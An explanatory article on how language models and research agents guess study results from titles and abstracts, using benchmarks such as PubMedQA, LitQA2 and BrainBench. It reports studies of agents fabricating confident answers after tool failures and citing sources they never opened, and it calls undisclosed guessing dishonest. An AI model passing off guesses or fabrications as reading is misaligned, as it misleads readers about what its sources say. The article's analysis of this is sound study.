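# How well language models predict study results from titles and abstracts, and why accurate guesses hide unread sources

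## Reading a study, remembering it and guessing its results

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given the title and abstract (the short summary at the start) of a scientific paper, it can often state what the study found. Sometimes it also gets details right that the abstract leaves out, although it was never given the rest of the paper. Many people now use language models to search the literature and write reports that cite it. A sentence in such a report may come from the study's text, from something the model absorbed in training, or from a good guess. A correct guess can produce exactly the same words as a correct reading, so a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone which one happened.

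### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The trained weights hold a kind of statistical summary of that text, including a good deal of published science.

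A language model writes by computing which tokens are likely to come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It has no separate step for looking up a fact. It uses the same process to repeat a famous result and to make up a plausible one, and both can be worded with equal certainty.

### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model that searches, opens pages and writes a cited report. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, divides the job into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. The agent works in a loop in which the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the software's result is added to the model's context, which is the text the model can draw on when it writes the next token.

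*OpenResearcher* (2026), a project that generates sample runs of research agents, uses only three commands. "Search" sends a query and returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short excerpt from the document). "Open" fetches the full content of one address. "Find" locates exact words in the open page. The agent takes notes as it works, then writes the report. Unless its designers add a rule against it, the agent can cite a paper that it found through "search" but never opened.

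Larger systems split the work among several agents, and then the one that writes the report may never see the page at all. In the systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, took apart, a "searcher" compresses the retrieved pages, a "researcher" turns the result into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the report. They compare this to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they checked sampled sentences against the input that each component had received. Only 3.8% of the snippets copied from pages had a fault, against 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes. (A missing citation counted as a fault too, so the second figure is not a rate of false statements.)

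### How a source stays unread

Paywalls are the obvious barrier to reading a study. Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, counted 124 million journal articles published from 1945 to 2025 and classed 30% of them as open. For articles published in 2025, the share was 61%. Hook did not count papers as open if publishers let anyone read them but released them under no licence.

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured how such barriers affect an actual search. They asked agents to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, and compared the results with a human-made list of 102. Without a university library login, OpenAI's Codex found 42 of them and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15. With the login, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79. The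 American Meteorological Society's website also blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login it found none of the society's 11 articles, even though the society makes its articles free after a year. Some older articles are online only as scanned images, so a text search cannot match their words.

An agent may receive only part of a source, even one it can reach. Many databases hold only the abstract. Elsevier's page *how deep is your deep research* lists more than 25 million full texts for its LeapSpace tool, alongside more than 107 million abstract and metadata records. Software also cuts long texts to fit length limits. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of how well agents find papers that inspire new research, normally showed agents only titles and abstracts. A variant let them read further but capped each reading at 12,000 characters, about 41% of the body of a typical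 paper. Even a text that arrives whole may be shortened later. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) generally condensed its agents' older full-text results into summaries as the run went on.

An agent may also cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that a system called Luna opened 9–19% of the links it cited and one called Sol opened 16–30%, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. Some search results were encrypted and may have included much of the page's text, so an unopened link leaves it uncertain whether the agent read the source.

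Whether an agent admits that it couldn't get the information it needed depends heavily on how its tool fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, sabotaged the tools of four agents. When a tool denied access, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest report of failure. When it returned data that was incomplete but plausible, 38.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found a similar split with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool signalled an error. When the tool signalled success but had blacked out the requested value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, compared with 3.5% when the text visibly broke off before the value.

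A paywalled article usually looks more like the success case, because the page loads without an error and shows a title, a list of authors and an abstract that reads as a finished text. An agent could easily overlook that the rest is missing. The comparison is loose, since these experiments used files, databases and invented company records. The contents of a study are also often fairly easy to guess, unlike the balance of a fictional bank account.

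### Three routes to the same sentence

Three words need fixed meanings here.

- **Reading** is taking a statement from text of the source that the agent received while doing the task. An abstract counts as text of the source, so an agent can read an abstract and still not have read the paper.
- **Recall** is producing a statement about the source from memory of the training data.
- **Inference**, or guessing, is producing a statement about the source from what is likely, given partial information about it.

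Recall alone is a poor basis for citations. *MagTrace* (2026) tested how well models trace findings about magnetic materials through the literature, scoring whether cited papers exist, qualify and support the claim. A model answering from memory scored 0.425, compared with 0.812 after a single search and 0.867 for a full agent. Among citations to real papers with abstracts, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of those from memory, 5% of those from the single search and 7% of those from the full agent.

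Searching has largely fixed one symptom of this, invented references. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an audit of 49 machine-written papers that found no invented references among 1,814. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traces at most about 5% of cited web addresses to the model's memory. But a model can find a real address by searching and still recall or guess the statement it attaches to it. This is presumably why Gusev and Bernal Neira count a search only when the agent retrieved and read the source.

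Recall and inference are hard to separate. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) suspect that models store most scientific articles as general patterns, because a single article is rarely repeated in the training text. If that is right, a model that seems to remember an obscure trial may be drawing on little more than how such trials usually turn out.

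An agent may also know a closed paper only through an open paper that describes it. Its statements about the closed paper are then only as good as that description. Hook looked at the open papers that cite a physics experiment from 2000. The early ones describe what the physicists built and mention that others disputed the interpretation, but they leave out the frequency band and the exact geometry. Two of them credit the experiment with a demonstration that a separate paper reported a year later.

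### An invented drug trial

Suppose researchers test a made-up drug, tarvolin, on 400 adults with chronic migraine. Half take the drug and half a placebo, for 12 weeks. The abstract says that monthly migraine days fell by 5.1 with tarvolin and by 3.6 with placebo. The agent receives the title and this abstract, and a paywall holds back the rest. Its report then makes four statements and cites the trial for each:

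| Statement in the report | Reading | Recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvolin cut monthly migraine days by 1.5 more than placebo | Possible: the abstract has both numbers | Possible if the training text covered the trial | Possible for the direction, unlikely for the exact figure |
| The benefit was smaller in patients whom earlier drugs had failed | Impossible | Possible if the training text covered this detail | Possible |
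| About 15% of participants dropped out | Impossible | Possible if the training text covered this detail | Possible as a rough figure |
| The authors name the short follow-up as a limitation | Possible only for the 12 weeks | Possible if the training text covered this detail | Possible |

Suppose also that the full paper confirms all four. The agent needed only the abstract and one subtraction to get the main result. The subgroup result (a result for one part of the participants) has few possible directions, and patients who are hard to treat probably respond less to the next drug as well. If most trials of this kind lose between 10% and 20% of their participants, a guess of "about 15%" will seldom be far from the dropout rate, even though that rate looks the hardest to guess because it is a number.

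The limitation combines reading and guessing. The agent read that the trial lasted 12 weeks, which is short for a chronic illness. That the paper lists this as a limitation is a very safe guess. If the journal published the trial after the model's training ended, the agent can't recall it and can only infer what the abstract omits.

### How to score a guess

The hit rate is the share of guesses that turn out to be correct. It means little without the chance level, the hit rate of random choice among the options offered. Say an agent sees the abstracts of 100 trials and must answer, for each, whether the drug worked less well in the hard-to-treat patients, yes or no. It gets 80 right. The chance level with two options is 50%, and the chance-corrected score is

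(hit rate − chance level) / (1 − chance level) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four options, chance would be 25%, and the same 80 correct answers would score 0.73. In Luo and colleagues' two-option test, the models' average accuracy of 81.4% gives a score of 0.63, and the human experts' 63.4% gives 0.27.

A hit rate needs to be compared with the base rate as well as the chance level. The base rate is how common an outcome is in a body of studies. If the true answer was "yes" in 70 of the 100 trials, a program that always answers "yes" gets 70 right without looking at a single title, compared with the 50 expected by chance. Replacing 0.50 with 0.70 in the formula lowers the agent's score from 0.60 to 0.33.

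In the weather study, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked which ones discuss the Spanish plume in substance and which mention it only in passing. Codex was right on 35% and Claude Code on 67%. But 84 of the 102 articles are passing mentions, so always answering "passing mention" would have been right on 82% without any reading. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the score above but estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 0.09 for Codex and 0.34 for Claude Code, and it would be 0 for always answering "passing mention".

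An open question such as "how many participants dropped out?" has no list of options, so we can't calculate a chance level until we decide how close a guess must be to count as correct. For tarvolin, almost any sensible guess would count as correct if the margin were five percentage points.

### When guessing is useful and when it is dishonest

Luo and colleagues point out that when a language model mixes past findings together while summarising a known paper, it makes an error, usually called a hallucination. They regard the same mixing as a strength when the model is predicting the outcome of an experiment whose results it has not been given. A good prediction can help a scientist decide which experiment to run.

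The tarvolin report does not fit neatly on either side. The task concerns a past result, since the trial is over and its dropout rate is on record, but an agent stopped by the paywall knows that rate no better than it knows next year's results. Whether a guess is useful or dishonest here depends on whether the agent tells the reader it is guessing. "The abstract gives no dropout rate; trials like this one often lose 10% to 20% of participants" is helpful if the agent has grounds for the range. "About 15% of participants dropped out", with a citation to the trial, is an undisclosed inference, meaning one presented as if the agent had read it in the source.

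The sentence is true and the source supports it, but the citation is not faithful because the agent never used the source's text. The sentence can still mislead readers, who look up a trial's dropout rate to find out whether that trial was unusual. A guess based on similar trials gives the usual figure whether or not this trial was unusual, so it cannot answer that question even when it is correct.

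Some human authors already tell readers how much of each source they read. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a paper on academic ebook collections, sorts its sources into those its authors could read in full, those they had only as an abstract, and those they knew through another work. When they had only the abstract, they report what it states and tell readers that they had nothing more. They do not use results they knew only from another paper's summary as evidence.

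## What titles and abstracts reveal, and what only the full paper contains

A paper has a title, an abstract, a main text with figures and tables, and often supplementary files. Each part helps a reader guess what the next one contains. Even a reader who has seen none of them can reasonably guess that the study reports success, because most published studies do.

### How often published studies report success

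*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) measured how often the results of psychology papers supported the first hypothesis tested. They did so in 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis, but in 44% of 71 registered reports. In the registered report format, a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

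A program that never opens a paper and always answers "the results supported the hypothesis" would be right on 96% of the ordinary psychology papers and 44% of the registered reports. Its chance-corrected scores would be 0.92 and −0.12, the second slightly worse than tossing a coin. Someone who read all the ordinary papers without a mistake would beat the program by only four percentage points, so an agent's hit rate on this question is almost no evidence of whether it read them. The same question is a reasonable test of whether it read a registered report.

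Some registered reports repeat earlier studies to see whether the results hold, and these lower the figure only slightly. Without direct replications, the share is 50%, according to the preprint of the same paper. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible factor is that registered reports suffer less from publication bias (journals and authors holding back null results), practices that produce too many false positives, or both.

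Other fields show a similar excess of positive results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites Daniele Fanelli's count of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, across many disciplines. The share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations about fluids, in which 93% claimed to beat the traditional methods. The excess is partly due to null results that never reach a journal. In one set of publicly funded experiments that Lee mentions, researchers wrote up only about a third of their null results.

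The base rate is crude, though. It covers only a paper's main hypothesis and doesn't indicate how large the effect was, whom it applied to or what else the researchers measured. The agent also needs at least a title to know what the hypothesis was.

### What a title gives away

Some titles state the finding, as in "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome." An agent that repeats this finding has read it, even if only in the title. Other titles give a topic or a question but not the result.

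Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, built a widely used test from both kinds of title, taken from PubMed, a search engine for biomedical articles. A program turned each title that states a finding into a question ("Do spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict…?") and marked the answer "no" if the title's verb was negated and "yes" otherwise. Of the resulting 211,300 questions, 92.8% had the answer "yes". Authors who put a finding in the title rarely phrase it as a negative. The high share of "yes" answers therefore reflects wording as well as results, since "the drug reduces pain" and "the drug fails to reduce pain" would both count as "yes".

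PubMedQA usually refers to a set of questions taken from paper titles that were already questions, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Two medical trainees labelled 1,000 of these "yes", "no" or "maybe". One saw the whole abstract, the other saw it without its conclusion, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The answers were 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe", so "yes" is still the best blind guess, but it is right much less often than for titles that state a finding.

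The last column below uses the chance-corrected score formula, with the 55.2% base rate in place of the chance level. A score of zero means the predictions were no better than always answering "yes".

| Who answered, and from what | Correct | Score above the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always answers "yes" | 55.2% | 0 |
| The best model of 2019, from the abstract without its conclusion | 68.1% | 0.29 |
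| One person, from the abstract without its conclusion | 78.0% | 0.51 |
| One person, from the whole abstract | 90.4% | 0.79 |

The model in the second row was given the results part of the abstract but scored only 13 points higher than a program given no text. When Jin and colleagues trained the model on the labelled questions alone, without the much larger automatically labelled sets, it scored 57%, hardly better than always answering "yes".

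None of these rows shows how well a model does from the title alone, because the standard test always supplies most of the abstract. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which presents a system for answering medical questions, uses a variant that removes the abstract and leaves only the 500 questions. Its stated purpose is to force a model to search for evidence, but a model can still remember the study or guess. A score on this variant shows the value of searching only when compared with the same model's score without its search tool, and with the roughly 55% that always answering "yes" would get.

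### Predicting a trial's result from the question

A test called Evidence Inference measures blind guessing better. For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues (2019) hired doctors to read reports of randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance) and write questions about them. Each question names a treatment, what the researchers compared it with, and an outcome, such as aspirin, placebo and the duration of headaches. The possible answers are that the treatment significantly raised the outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference.

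The full set had 10,137 questions about 2,419 articles. The most common answer was "no significant difference", at 44%, whereas the success rate in psychology was 96%. Besides the difference in field, the two figures count different things. Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in each paper, which authors usually care about most, while the doctors wrote roughly four questions per article and so covered much more than the main result. Guessing "it worked" is probably much less reliable for a paper's smaller claims than for its main one.

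Lehman and colleagues then gave a model the question without the article, a check that many test designers skip. A year later, in *Evidence Inference 2.0*, DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) enlarged the dataset by a quarter and repeated the check with a stronger model that had already been trained on a large body of scientific text.

Both teams report the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. An answer's F1 score rises when a model finds more of its true cases and falls when the model gives that answer wrongly more often.

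| What the model received | Lehman and colleagues, 2019 | DeYoung and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common answer) | 0.195 | not reported |
| The question only | 0.472 | 0.511 |
| The question and the article | 0.520 | 0.780 |
| The question and the passage with the answer | 0.739 | 0.851 |

The first row makes the others look better than they are. It shows a program that always gives the same answer, so it scores zero on the other two answers, which lowers its average. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 0.33 on the 2019 test questions. Given only the question, the 2019 model still scored well above that. It also beat a hand-written program (0.354) that searched the article for the relevant sentence and its p-value, the usual statistic for judging significance. One of the simpler neural models did worse with the article (0.440) than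 without it.

F1 has no fixed chance level, but average recall does. Recall is the share of true cases of an answer that the model identifies correctly, averaged here over "raised", "lowered" and "no difference". A program that ignores its input will get one-third on average, however often it gives each answer. The question-only models got 46.8% in 2019 and 51.5% in 2020, for chance-corrected scores of 0.20 and 0.27. With the article, the chance-corrected scores were 0.28 and 0.67.

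The benefit of having the article became much larger in a year, while the question-only score barely changed. The benefit was small in 2019 because the models of the time were bad at finding one relevant sentence among 4,200 words, not because trial reports add little to a good guess. A small gap between guessing and reading can mean either that the answers are easy to guess or that the model reads poorly.

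The question carries some information about a trial's result, and Lehman and colleagues suggest this is because certain kinds of treatment tend to go with significant or insignificant results. A model can learn that pattern without any details of the particular trial. The questions are also a fair stand-in for titles, since a typical trial title names the treatment, the comparison and the condition.

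The figures don't apply directly to today's research agents. Both models were trained on thousands of labelled questions from the same collection, so they had learned how often each answer occurs there, which an agent without that training has not. But a current language model encodes far more information about drugs and diseases than any model available in 2020. It would probably score above 0.51, though it would recall some of the correct answers rather than predict them, because the articles are old enough to be in its training data.

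### What the abstract settles

An agent that has the abstract can read the headline result instead of guessing it, but it can read only some of the paper's other findings there. The abstract alone was enough to answer 48.4% of the questions that DeYoung and colleagues added in 2020, and 63.0% of the passages that the doctors marked as evidence came from outside the abstract. In the 2019 set, the marked evidence was in the abstract 40.5% of the time.

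The 48.4% depends partly on the instructions. DeYoung and colleagues asked the doctors to write at most five questions per article, with at least one from the body. The doctors wrote fewer than four per article on average, so at least a quarter of the questions had to come from the body. A long trial report contains dozens of comparisons, and if the doctors had covered them all, the share answerable from the abstract would surely have been much lower.

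The 2020 model got an F1 of 0.776 on a version of the test restricted to abstracts and the questions they answer, and 0.780 on the full test. The two versions contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can read a result from an abstract about as well as from a full article.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how an agent with only abstracts would perform. On 100 questions like those of 2020, the abstract would settle 48, and the agent would get about 37 of those right at the 2020 model's rate of 77.7%. It would have to guess the other 52 from the question alone, and at 51.5% it would get about 27 right. Guesses would then make up about four in ten of its 64 correct answers. The estimate ignores any hints the abstract gives about those 52, and it assumes that results found only in the body are as easy to guess as the rest, which nobody has checked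 here. The exact split matters less than the fact that correct guesses look the same as correct answers based on the abstract.

Hints in the abstract can also mislead. In 62.9% of the articles in the 2020 additions, at least two questions had different answers. Lehman and colleagues cite a trial of infliximab, an anti-inflammatory drug. Compared with placebo, it made no significant difference to menstrual pain, yet patients on infliximab took significantly more painkillers. A reader who knew only the first result would probably not have guessed the second. Similarly, a reader who learned from the abstract that a drug worked and assumed it worked on every outcome measured would be wrong about many of these articles.

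Authors also choose which results to put in the abstract. In medicine, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results justify, typically when the main outcome showed no significant difference. The authors might lead with a secondary outcome that did improve, or write a conclusion about a subgroup. If the tarvolin trial had set out to reduce disability and failed, its abstract might have focused on migraine days instead. An agent could then copy every number correctly and still mislead readers about the trial. Its guesses about the rest of the paper would be too favorable as well, because it would be extrapolating from the best results. Abstracts can also contain plain errors, for instance when authors correct a table late and forget to update the matching figure in the abstract. An agent can catch such an error only by comparing the abstract with the body.

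In PubMedQA, the trainee who saw the abstract's conclusion agreed with the final label about 12 percentage points more often than the trainee who did not. The gap is only a rough indication of how much the conclusion adds, because the trainees were different people and they settled the final labels by discussion. Still, it fits the idea that the numbers in an abstract often leave room for interpretation, which the concluding sentence supplies. An agent that repeats that sentence is reporting an interpretation, and it needs the full results to judge whether the interpretation is fair.

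Abstracts seem slightly harder to interpret precisely than full articles, even when a model is given the right passage. When DeYoung and colleagues gave their model the exact evidence passage, it scored 0.851 on full articles and 0.824 on abstracts, perhaps because abstracts describe results in more general language. Abstracts can also contain too little detail to be useful as background. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict which of two AI methods would work better. It was correct in 42.0% of cases unaided, 38.8% with abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

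### Questions that only the full text can answer

LitQA2 was designed to make guessing fail, whereas the questions in the tests so far just happen to be hard or easy to guess. Its 248 multiple-choice questions about biology papers are part of LAB-Bench, a larger suite of research tasks. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe how they and hired experts wrote the questions.

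The question writers picked papers from the previous three years and looked for obscure, intermediate findings. The answer had to be in the main text, impossible to work out from the title or abstract, and ideally present only once in the scientific literature. The wrong options had to be plausible, and writers often took them from the same paper, for example by listing other genes it discusses. The team sometimes tried draft questions on ChatGPT to make sure it could not answer them easily, and searched Google Scholar for the sentence that gave the answer. They dropped questions that a person or an AI system could answer from a different source.

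The wrong options in a multiple-choice test need careful design because a system that can rule out two of four options from general knowledge will get 50% on average by guessing between the other two, and a reader can't tell from the score that it guessed. LitQA2 also offers the option "insufficient information", which separates wrong answers from refusals. Skarlinski and colleagues report both accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision, the share correct among the questions the system chose to answer.

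Their own agent, PaperQA2, searches for papers, ranks passages from them and answers from the best ones. It reached 66.0% accuracy and 85.2% precision. Nine people who had or were working towards biology-related doctorates took the same test, with about a week per batch of questions and access to their universities' journal subscriptions. They reached 67.7% accuracy and 73.8% precision. Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of questions answered, which was about 92% for the people and 77% for PaperQA2. The people got roughly 24% of all questions wrong, and PaperQA2 roughly 11%. The people seem to have been much more willing to guess when they couldn't find the paper, and their cash bonus rewarded correct answers without deducting anything for wrong ones.

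Language models without retrieval did worse than every search-based system in the comparison except Elicit, a commercial tool. The newer *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested CWM and several comparable open models on LitQA2, both with no context and with PaperQA2 loaded with all the relevant papers. These models also scored much higher with access to the papers. All of them scored below human experts on the other LAB-Bench tasks in the evaluation.

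LitQA2 does not eliminate guessing, even though each question was written to require one particular paper. Skarlinski and colleagues found that PaperQA2 answered some questions correctly without citing the required paper. They explain that the agent sometimes found the same information elsewhere, sometimes found enough to rule out the wrong options, and sometimes found material that made it "confident enough to guess".

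Such a test becomes unreliable when its answers leak. Part of LitQA2 was public on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other websites copied it. In a later round, some people scored above 90% on question sets where earlier participants had averaged 66.3%, because a Google search now returned the answers. The team threw out the affected results. A language model trained on such a copy has the same advantage, without a search that anyone could observe.

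*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced LitQA2 with LitQA3, a set of 168 questions without answer options. Some are reworded LitQA2 questions, but most are new. A model has to produce the answer itself, so it cannot pick the right option by luck or elimination. On the task types shared by the old and new suites, accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that drop comes from harder tasks and more realistic inputs, so it does not measure how much guessing the old format allowed. Search tools again helped substantially on LitQA3.

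*LABBench2* also includes questions about supplementary files. These remained much harder than questions about the main text, even for models with web search. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is because researchers publish supplementary material in a mix of spreadsheets, PDFs and figures. On questions about figures and tables, models did best when they received the image itself, worse when they received the whole paper and had to find the figure, and worst when they had to find the paper first. An agent with the full text can therefore still miss the graph containing the result.

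LitQA2's writers deliberately chose details that are hard to guess and discarded many that could be guessed. A trial's dropout rate would make a poor question, for example, because "about 15%" is so often nearly right. LitQA2 shows that papers contain many facts that general knowledge can't supply. It wasn't built to measure what share of the statements in an actual research report are such facts, so it doesn't show that models can't guess what full papers contain.

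Another part of *LABBench2* contains the opposite kind of question, in which models must explain why a panel of medical experts judged a study unsuitable for answering a research question. Laurent and colleagues took 150 such cases from published reviews and checked by hand that a specialist could answer each one from the research question and the study's design alone. Models can often make this sort of criticism without seeing any results, so a study's limitations are among the easiest details to guess, even though citing them suggests careful reading.

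### Sorting the claims about tarvolin

The abstract of the invented migraine trial gave the number of participants, the length of the trial and the fall in monthly migraine days in each group. The table below lists the four statements from the agent's report and four more that a report might contain.

| Claim about the trial | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tarvolin cut monthly migraine days by 1.5 more than placebo | Stated in the abstract | It takes one subtraction |
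| The difference was statistically significant | Guessable | The abstract gives no test, but published studies usually report success on their main question |
| The benefit was smaller in patients whom earlier drugs had failed | Guessable | There are few possible answers, and one is more likely than the others |
| About 15% of participants dropped out | Guessable | Similar trials supply a range |
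| The authors name the short follow-up as a limitation | Guessable | It follows from the 12-week design |
| Patients on tarvolin took fewer painkillers | Guessable, with more risk | It would fit with fewer migraines, but in the infliximab trial painkiller use went up |
| 61 of the 400 participants dropped out | Not guessable | Many nearby numbers are just as likely |
| The researchers halved the dose for nine patients with abnormal liver tests | Not guessable | Nothing in the abstract points to it |

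Two of the rows, "about 15%" and "61 of the 400", describe the same dropout rate, but only the second is hard to produce without the paper or a memory of it. How easily a claim can be guessed depends on its precision as well as its subject. An agent that has seen only the abstract can stay accurate by being vague, and a reader may mistake the vagueness for ordinary summarising.

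## Choosing the real result from two versions of an abstract

Luo and colleagues built BrainBench to see whether language models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments. Each question gives two versions of one abstract, the real one and a copy with a changed result, and the task is to pick the real one. This tests the ability to work out a study's result from its background and methods, a skill close to guessing the unread part of a paper. Models averaged 81.4% and human experts 63.4%.

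### How the cases were made

Neuroscientists on the team rewrote the findings in 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, leaving the background and methods unchanged. A typical edit swapped the roles of two brain regions or turned "decreases" into "increases". The altered abstract had to misreport the study's findings but remain coherent, so reversing one result often meant changing several other words to match. Experts and GPT-4 then checked the cases. GPT-4 also wrote 100 extra cases, which the team scored separately with similar results.

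If the tarvolin trial were a case, the altered abstract might say that monthly migraine days fell by 3.6 with the drug and 5.1 with placebo, and conclude that the drug doesn't work.

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and a newsletter and kept the 171 who passed their checks. They averaged 10.1 years of experience. Each participant saw nine cases, six of them from the human-edited set, and rated their confidence and expertise on each. The team excluded answers given in under five seconds and answers about studies the participant recognised.

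### Perplexity

Nobody asks the models which abstract is real. The researchers feed each version to the model separately and compute its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of t tokens, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₜ] )

where each p is the probability that the model gave to a token, given all the tokens before it. This amounts to multiplying all the probabilities together, taking the t-th root and turning the result upside down. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

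If a model gives the three words in "tarvolin reduces pain" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.05. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.05, or 20, which is 2.71. This means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been picking among 2.71 equally likely words each time. If "increases" replaces "reduces" and has a probability of only 0.1, while the other two probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 0.0125 and the perplexity rises to 4.31. The first version has the lower perplexity, so it counts as the model's choice.

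The example keeps the probability of "pain" fixed, but in practice a changed word also alters the probabilities of the words after it. The text before the first change is the same in both versions and contributes equally to each, so the choice depends on the probabilities of the altered words and everything after them.

In a real abstract, the margin can be tiny. If the same word changed in a 300-token text and the probabilities of the other tokens stayed the same, the two perplexities would differ by less than half a percent. The size of the gap doesn't affect the score.

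*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) applies the same measure to single abstracts to estimate how surprising a paper is.

### Models against neuroscientists

Luo and colleagues tested 15 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Galactica families. All beat the human average, and the models were ahead in all five subfields of neuroscience. Size made little difference above about 7 billion weights.

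Models tuned for conversation scored roughly two to four percentage points lower than their base models. Research agents generally run on models tuned to follow instructions, so the best BrainBench scores are probably a little higher than those agents would get.

When the team counted only the answers from people in the top 20% of self-rated expertise on a given case, human accuracy rose from 63.4% to 66.2%. The gain was small, but the top 20% began at around 50 on a scale that ran to 100, according to the supplement to Luo and colleagues' preprint, so few of these people can have considered themselves specialists in the study they were judging. The participants were also volunteers answering an online survey. The comparison shows that models beat neuroscientists making quick judgments across their field, but it is weaker evidence of how models compare with specialists who have hours to think.

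The team then gave one model, Mistral-7B, extra training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. On 200 cases, that is six more correct answers, about what chance could produce. Luo and colleagues' significance test for this step compares the perplexity of the real abstracts before and after training. It shows that the model got better at predicting neuroscience text, but it doesn't directly show that the model got better at picking results.

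They also report that the models are well calibrated. For each case they took the gap between the two perplexities as the model's confidence, sorted the cases by that gap into 20 groups, and found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model. This is useful, but a perplexity gap isn't a probability. The result shows that a model is right more often when the gap is wide, and not that it is right 90% of the time when it is "90% sure". A reader of a research agent's report also never sees the gap. (SciPredict, a later test of predictions from descriptions of experiments, also examines calibration.)

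### Where the right answers come from

A score of 81.4% could have several explanations, and Luo and colleagues ran a series of checks to separate them.

The models' accuracy fell sharply when the team scored them again on single sentences containing an altered result, with the background and methods removed. Most of their advantage therefore depends on the rest of the abstract. The altered sentences alone might still give some help, perhaps because "increases" is a more common word than "decreases" in that position.

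The rest of the abstract might help only by indicating the topic, such as memory in mice. To test this, the researchers replaced sentences with ones from other abstracts in the same subfield. Accuracy again dropped well below the level for intact abstracts, though not as far as with no context. The benefit therefore comes partly from general information about the field and partly from details of the particular study.

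The supplement to the preprint tracks the perplexity gap word by word. For more than half the abstracts, the model favoured the real version at the first altered word and still did at the end. In other cases it first favoured the altered version, then switched to the real one as it read later sentences, which also suggests it was combining evidence from different parts of the abstract.

#### Memory

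The abstracts might have been in the models' training data. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it, with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. A model has probably memorised a text that has low perplexity but is hard to compress. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

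This check can detect a speech that appears thousands of times online, but it apparently can't detect an abstract that appeared only once in a model's training data. For some models the researchers knew which papers had been in the training data, and the ratios for those papers overlapped heavily with the ratios for other papers.

The dates are better evidence that the models had not seen the abstracts in training. Training data for Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon ended between July and December 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts (Mistral's date is unknown). Some of the studies could have circulated earlier as preprints, which would have made papers from early 2023 easier for the models. The team found no such effect in the three models they checked, where the correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03.

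The most convincing check for memorization was to train models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. Luo and colleagues left out preprints and the test abstracts, so these models can't have been remembering the answers. They used GPT-2, a small, old design from OpenAI. The version with 124 million weights scored 63%, about the same as the human experts, and the version with 774 million scored 72%. The published article calls the small model's result superhuman, but only the larger model clearly beat the experts. Both scored well below the 81.4% average, a gap the team attributes to model size and the quality of training data.

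#### Reversed text

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with every character in reverse order. No person could learn neuroscience this way. The reversed models did at least as well on BrainBench as the ordinary ones, and the largest beat the human experts. The researchers conclude that language models are general pattern learners, and that success at such tasks is poor evidence that they process language as people do.

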